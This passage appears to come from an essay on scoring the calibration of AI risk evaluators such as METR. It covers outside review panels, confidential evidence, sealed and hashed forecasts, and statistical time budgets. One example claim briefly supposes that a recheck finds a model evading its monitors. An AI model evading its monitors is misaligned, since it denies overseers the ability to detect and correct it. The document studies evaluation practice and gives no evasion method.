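An outside panel could include a statistician, a fraud investigator and someone who studies accidents in another industry. These members would be more likely to ask why passing a test should count as being able to do the real task, but they would have less access. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A panel that meets a few times a year can't repeat that work.

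A panel can settle a well-written claim with much less evidence than the evaluator needed to make the judgment. If the claim is that a recheck will find a model evading its monitors, the panel needs only the results of the recheck and enough of the records to confirm them.

The best arrangement is probably for the evaluator to settle its own claims and for the panel to recheck every disputed claim and a random sample of the rest. If the evaluator has wrongly settled ten of 96 claims, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The panel should draw the sample only after the evaluator has settled everything, so that the evaluator can't take extra care over the claims it expects the panel to see.

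### When the evidence is confidential

Confidentiality makes outside scoring harder. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's November estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic said the details could speed up its competitors' work. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it.

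The evidence METR could publish leaves room for disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader might therefore prefer a lower figure than METR's, but can't tell whether the evidence METR couldn't publish would justify the higher one.

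British MPs have run into the same problem. The House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He granted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

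If Anthropic agreed, the MPs could check whether METR's conclusion followed from the evidence. The public would then have to trust the MPs as well as METR, though the two would probably share few assumptions.

Cotra makes the general case for publishing as much evidence as possible. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether it investigated well. If it must also publish its evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Outside scientists also stand to gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, so they may notice different weaknesses. Cotra admits that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not share its prompts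 or code.

METR partly does this in its reviews. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Its standard was looser in the Frontier Risk Report, where it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Published evidence doesn't measure calibration, though. Readers could find METR's reasoning excellent every time and still not know how often the claims it makes with 90% confidence come true. A scorekeeper can check probabilities against outcomes even if nobody publishes the reasoning behind them.

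### Sealed forecasts

A workable compromise is for the evaluator to seal and date forecasts that depend on confidential evidence, then open them once the evidence is less sensitive. A trusted outsider could hold the sealed copies. The evaluator could also publish a hash of each forecast, which is a short string of characters computed from its text. Changing the text even slightly produces a different hash, so anyone can later confirm that the opened forecast is the original.

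The evaluator should add a long random number to the text before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every probability from 0% to 100% until one produced the published hash.

METR could have used this method in its November assessment. To invent an example, it might have sealed a 70% forecast that Anthropic's best model in May 2027 would exceed a particular score on the company's internal index. Disclosing that score would reveal too much in 2026 but perhaps very little by 2028.

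Evaluators could also seal their expectations before they see confidential evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If each member had sealed an estimate in August, before starting work at Anthropic, a scorekeeper could now measure how much the evidence had changed their estimates and whether they had all begun with the same wrong assumption.

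There are three ways to abuse sealed forecasts, and rules can limit each. An evaluator might seal several contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, so it should publish a numbered list of its sealed forecasts and open every one by a fixed date. A company might refuse to let an embarrassing forecast be opened, so the agreement should let the company remove only specific facts. Even if the event must stay secret, the outsider can publish the probability and whether the event happened, which is all a Brier score requires. A company might also end the evaluator's access before the outcome is known, so the agreement should require the company to give the outsider whatever is needed to settle the claim.

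After a few years of sealed forecasts, readers will know how much to trust an evaluator's verdict when they can't see the evidence for it. The forecasts don't help a government that has to act now.

### A plan for each year

Suppose an evaluator publishes eight reports a year, each with 12 scoreable claims, and gives a third of those 96 claims a 90% probability. At 32 such claims a year, it would need nearly three years to collect the 85 that give it a good chance of noticing if only 80% of them come true. If the claims have six-month deadlines, it would have to wait another six months for the answer.

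Even that estimate is optimistic, because it treats the claims as independent. Each report would contain about four claims at 90%, usually about the same model. If their errors correlate at 0.3, those four claims carry about as much information as two independent ones, and collecting the equivalent of 85 independent claims takes five years.

Some results arrive much sooner. If five staff members write down their probabilities separately before discussing them, the first report gives a rough idea of their noise. When the first deadlines pass, the evaluator learns how many of its claims were too vague to settle. About a fifth of the Canadian analysts' numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. A dozen claims at 90%, which the evaluator would make in under five months, can reveal overconfidence as bad as that of Friedman's officials.

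After a year, the 32 claims made at 90% confidence provide a modest test. If the evaluator is perfectly calibrated, there is only about a 4% chance that seven or more of them will fail. If its 90% claims come true 80% of the time, that chance is 46%, so a test that uses seven failures as its threshold would miss the overconfidence slightly more often than not.

Pooling all 96 claims gives a better test of whether the evaluator tends to rate models as too dangerous or too safe. The scorekeeper rewrites each claim so that a higher probability means greater danger, then compares the average probability with the share that came true. If a third of the claims are at 90% and the rest are at 70% or 30%, a gap of more than about eight percentage points is unlikely to be luck. If the 12 claims in each report tend to go wrong together, again with a correlation of 0.3, the gap has to be about 17 points.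 The test could still reveal a bias like the 30-point one that evaluators A, B and C shared.

The next table gives a rough time budget. The times are assumptions, and an evaluator should replace them with its own after the first few reports.

| Task | Time allowed | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing claims and the rules for settling them | 2 days per report | 16 |
| Separate estimates before discussion | 5 people, 2 hours each per report | 10 |
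| Settling outcomes | 2 hours per claim | 24 |
| Outside panel's recheck of 20 claims | 3 people, 2 hours each per claim | 15 |
| Analyzing and publishing the scores | | 10 |
| Total | | 75 |

That is about a third of one person's working year, and a little over half the time METR spent on its November assessment. For an organization of METR's size, it is about 1% of staff time. Settling claims that need new experiments would take more work, so the evaluator should base most of its claims on tests and incident reviews that will happen anyway.

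A known-answer test with 12 models would add about 48 days at the pace of UK AISI's auditors, not counting the time needed to build the models. That is a lot of work, but the evaluator would have results within weeks.

### Programs that exist only on paper

Scoring can continue for years without improving anyone's judgment. One sign of this is a record full of safe claims. If an evaluator assigns 99% probability to 80 of its 96 claims, it should expect fewer than one of those 80 to fail, and it will learn almost nothing from a good year. Its annual report should therefore list how many claims it made at each level of probability.

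Another sign is that disputed claims disappear from the score. Suppose an evaluator assigns 90% confidence to each of 32 claims, and 25 of them (78%) turn out to be true. If the evaluator drops four of the seven failures because someone disputes the outcome, 25 of the remaining 28 are true, or 89%, and the score no longer shows the overconfidence. The scorekeeper can prevent this by publishing two figures, one that leaves out disputed claims and one that counts them all as errors.

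The most telling sign is that no judgment changes because of the scores. The American market had thousands of users and careful records but hardly affected finished reports. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. One interviewee objected that a requirement would only encourage box-ticking.

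AI evaluators could meet that objection by publishing a yearly list of what they changed because of their scores, such as a probability they revised, a test they dropped or an assumption they no longer make. An empty list might be reasonable after one year, when most results are still compatible with luck. But if claims made with 90% confidence have failed twice as often as they should for three years and the list is still empty, the people who write the verdicts are ignoring the scores.
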